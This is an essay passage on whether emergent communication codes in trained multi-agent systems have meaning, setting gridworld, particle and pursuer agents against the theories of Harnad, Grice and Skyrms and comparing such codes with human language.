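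The agents do borrow their categories from the designers, whose program has already found the goal, told it apart from everything else and assigned it to one of 25 squares. Harnad considers picking things out in this way the hard part of grounding. In his proposal, names rest on two kinds of representation that are not symbols. Iconic representations copy what the senses receive and let an agent judge how alike two things are. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else.

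Harnad allows that some categorical representations may be innate, so the gridworld's one-hot input could count as an innate goal detector, supplied by the designers instead of by evolution. This defence seems fair for a single, fixed category. It is less convincing when the agents are given the categories that their code is supposed to show they discovered. The particles, for example, receive goals already divided into an action, a place and an agent. *Rat big, cat eaten!* (Baroni, 2020) similarly points out that an agent whose input includes "colour: red" never has to find out what red hair and red tomatoes have in common. Pictures don't guarantee a better result, though, since Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents saw photographs and their symbols worked almost as well on noise.

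Even with better inputs, the agents' signals would not meet another of Harnad's requirements, that names combine to form statements. Without this, a name that reliably picks out horses is only part of "an inert taxonomy". If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "zebra" can get its grounding from their combination, and someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one. A single gridworld symbol doesn't combine with anything, so by Harnad's standard we could not translate it as "the goal is in the upper left room". The particles' GOTO and BLUE do combine, so they come closer to meeting the requirement, but they form only a narrow range of instructions.

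Gaze and position involve no arbitrary tokens, so the problem of connecting tokens to the world hardly arises for them. But that doesn't make them meaningful. Harnad says that the image in a camera doesn't mean the objects it shows, and the same argument could apply to one pursuer's view of another.

Some critics think no program's signals can mean anything to it. The philosopher John Searle argued that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's criticism covers neural networks too, while Stevan Harnad's covers only systems built from explicit symbols. Harnad says that names in a neural network are grounded but can't combine systematically, which describes many emergent codes well.

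Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents a dilemma for the theory that the mind is a computer. If the mind computes with meaningful symbols, the meaning was there from the start. If it computes with meaningless ones, none of its processes is about anything, so none could ground the symbols. Skyrms's urns are a possible counterexample, because adding a ball after each success isn't about anything yet produces a signalling system. But this helps only if a signalling system has meaning, which Müller's side would deny. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) finds the traditional version of the problem unsatisfactory for the related reason that it seems to rule out success in advance.

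### Intention

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts by distinguishing two senses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, which Grice calls natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it still has room, because the conductor can make a mistake. Grice calls this nonnatural meaning.

To mean something in the nonnatural sense, a person must intend to produce some effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise this intention. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, so only the drawing has nonnatural meaning.

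Grice also argues that a learned association is not enough for meaning. People put on tail coats before a dance, and others learn to infer that they are going to one, but wearing the coat doesn't *mean* that. This is a problem for any account of meaning based on information alone, but less so for functional content or for Smit's distinction between cues and signals, because people wear the coat for the dance and not to inform onlookers.

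The gridworld symbol fails Grice's test by design. The sender's only input is the goal's location, so it cannot represent the receiver or what the receiver might recognise. The receiver has no representation of a sender either.

Pointing is more promising, since Grice thinks that pointing to a door to get someone to leave can have nonnatural meaning. Throwing money out of the window to get a greedy man to leave doesn't, because he would go after the money whatever he thought the thrower was trying to do. For a particle's gaze to have nonnatural meaning, its partner would have to go to the landmark because it recognised what the pointing particle was trying to do. In the experiments with symbols, the particles did learn to guess one another's goals, which is a step towards such recognition. But the guesses didn't influence their actions, so they can't be why a particle went to its landmark.

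The pursuer fails Grice's test for meaning even if we assume that it has intentions. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by waving with one who stops it by standing in the way. A pursuer that closes an escape route is like the policeman standing in the way, because its teammate can see where the gap is without recognising any purpose.

Tian and colleagues' bridge players come closer than any of these three, because they earn a reward for moving their partner's belief towards the truth, which resembles Grice's intended effect. But the partner treats a bid as evidence of the hand, much as a doctor treats spots as evidence of measles, and does not separately estimate what the bidder is trying to convey.

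Grice answers the objection that his account is too demanding even for people, who rarely plan their remarks in such detail, by saying that intentions don't have to be conscious plans. We judge them from context, and presume that people intend the normal consequences of their actions. By that standard, a trained sender could be said to intend to get the receiver to the goal, but it is much harder to find behaviour showing that it intends the receiver to recognise this intention. *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy* relaxes the account a little by requiring only that a speaker rely on this recognition, not specifically intend it. The audience still has to recognise the speaker's intention and trust it, so the change doesn't help the case that the gridworld agents' signals have meaning in Grice's sense.

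Skyrms replies more radically that "all meaning is natural meaning". He thinks Grice found a real distinction, but that it separates conventional from non-conventional meaning, and that natural processes such as learning create the conventions. Intentions are then a special case in which the state a sender observes is what it wants to communicate, and the receiver's act is to work this out.

### Grounded and arbitrary at once

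A code can be grounded, arbitrary, both or neither. Grounding concerns what a signal is tied to, while arbitrariness concerns whether its form could have been different. We can test whether a gridworld symbol is grounded by moving the goal and seeing whether the symbol changes. To test whether it is arbitrary, we can swap the symbols in both networks and see whether the reward changes.

| | Another form would work as well | The form matters |
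|---|---|---|
| **Tied to something in the world** | The gridworld symbol for the upper left room | A pursuer's position |
| **Not tied to anything** | A symbol chosen at random | A drawing of a 7 by an agent that draws a 7 whatever it sees |

Harnad says that names are usually arbitrary but can still be grounded, and he gives "horse" as one example. He objects to a system made up only of arbitrary shapes.

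Signals can also be more or less arbitrary. In a task where gaze has no other use, pointing is arbitrary with respect to the reward but less so with respect to learning. Skyrms similarly allows that some signals are naturally salient, and treats the fully symmetrical game as the worst case for signalling to emerge.

People who call a code "merely arbitrary" may really be objecting that outsiders can't read it. That is a fair objection to a robot that has to work with strangers, but it doesn't make the code any less meaningful, just as a Finnish word is no less meaningful because most people don't know it.

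### Codes and languages

A signal can have a meaning without being part of a language. Grice is inclined to say that a red traffic light means that the traffic has to stop, but traffic lights are not a language. All three of our examples can reasonably be grouped with traffic lights. The gridworld sender picks one symbol from a fixed list, so it can never say anything new. The particle can look at a landmark, but it can't refer to past events, and a pursuer's position gives information only about the current chase. Each code is also used by a handful of agents at most.

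Zubek and colleagues add that natural languages contain many words that don't correspond to objects or events. People use them to speculate about abstract things, exploit ambiguity and adjust to each other as they talk. Peters and colleagues exclude signalling by position from their survey of emergent language.

The usual reply is that these features come in degrees. Baroni points out that children communicate a lot with two-word phrases, and that most linguists think our ancestors went through a similar stage, called protolanguage. Baroni would be content with agents that could say things like "rat big". They could describe a more complicated event by putting such phrases side by side, as in "rat eating… cat eaten". They would need to sort what they perceive into categories, invent words for new things and combine a thing with a property. Skyrms also expects that complex signals developed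 gradually, and says they are not unique to humans.

The requirement of a shared community is especially open to this reply. *Convention for One* argues that even a single person can have conventions, because some of the problems that conventions solve arise between a person's present and future selves. If so, the particles' code could be conventional even though they all run copies of one network. On a larger scale, Lazaridou and Baroni describe experiments in which two communities of similar size came into contact and developed a mixed code simpler than either original.

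Harnad would disagree about combination. He defines a symbol system by eight properties, including explicit rules for combining symbols and a systematic interpretation of the results, and argues that weakening them makes "symbolic" little more than a metaphor. In his view, no part is symbolic by itself. Zubek and colleagues also doubt that researchers will reach language by making current models bigger and more complicated. They think the field is stuck because it assumes that communicating means transmitting messages about objects.

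A code can resemble human language in one respect and differ greatly from it in another. Lazaridou and Baroni report that agents divide up what they talk about as economically as human languages do. But when some inputs were much more common than others, agents gave the longest messages to the most common ones, the opposite of what people do. Nothing pushed the networks toward short messages, and longer ones were easier to tell apart. So even if each feature comes in degrees, saying which features a code has is more informative than placing it on a single scale from code to language.

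### What evidence could settle

Skyrms and Grice could agree about every number in the gridworld networks and still disagree about whether the symbol means anything, because they define "meaning" differently. No experiment would settle that disagreement. Whether a one-hot input counts as an innate detector also depends on the definition, so an experiment wouldn't settle that either. Definitions can also make a question trivial. Peters and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Watzlawick's principle that "one cannot not communicate", and by that standard every visible pursuer communicates.

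Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether a pursuer uses its teammate's position at all, or whether agents can invent words. Baroni says researchers have not studied word invention systematically. The particles ignored landmarks in unfamiliar colours, but they had finished training before they saw them. If they kept training with a new colour and some unused symbols, they might add a word for the colour or have to rebuild the whole code.

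Philosophers disagree about whether intention or convention comes first in human language. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that the most basic intentions to mean something already presuppose conventional meaning. Simons (2018), in *Convention, Intention and the Conversational Record*, uses evidence from how children acquire language to argue that Grice was right to put intention first. Trained agents can contribute only a little to this debate, because they show that stable codes can form without communicative intentions but not that human languages began that way.

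Recognition of intention is the hardest to test. Suppose a particle sometimes looks at a landmark to inform its partner and sometimes because its own goal is to look there. If the partner follows only the informative looks, it might be recognising their purpose, or it might have learned that looks in certain situations tend to be followed by reward. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter would need new situations in which the familiar clues are missing or misleading and the partner can tell the looks apart only by working out what the other particle knows and wants.
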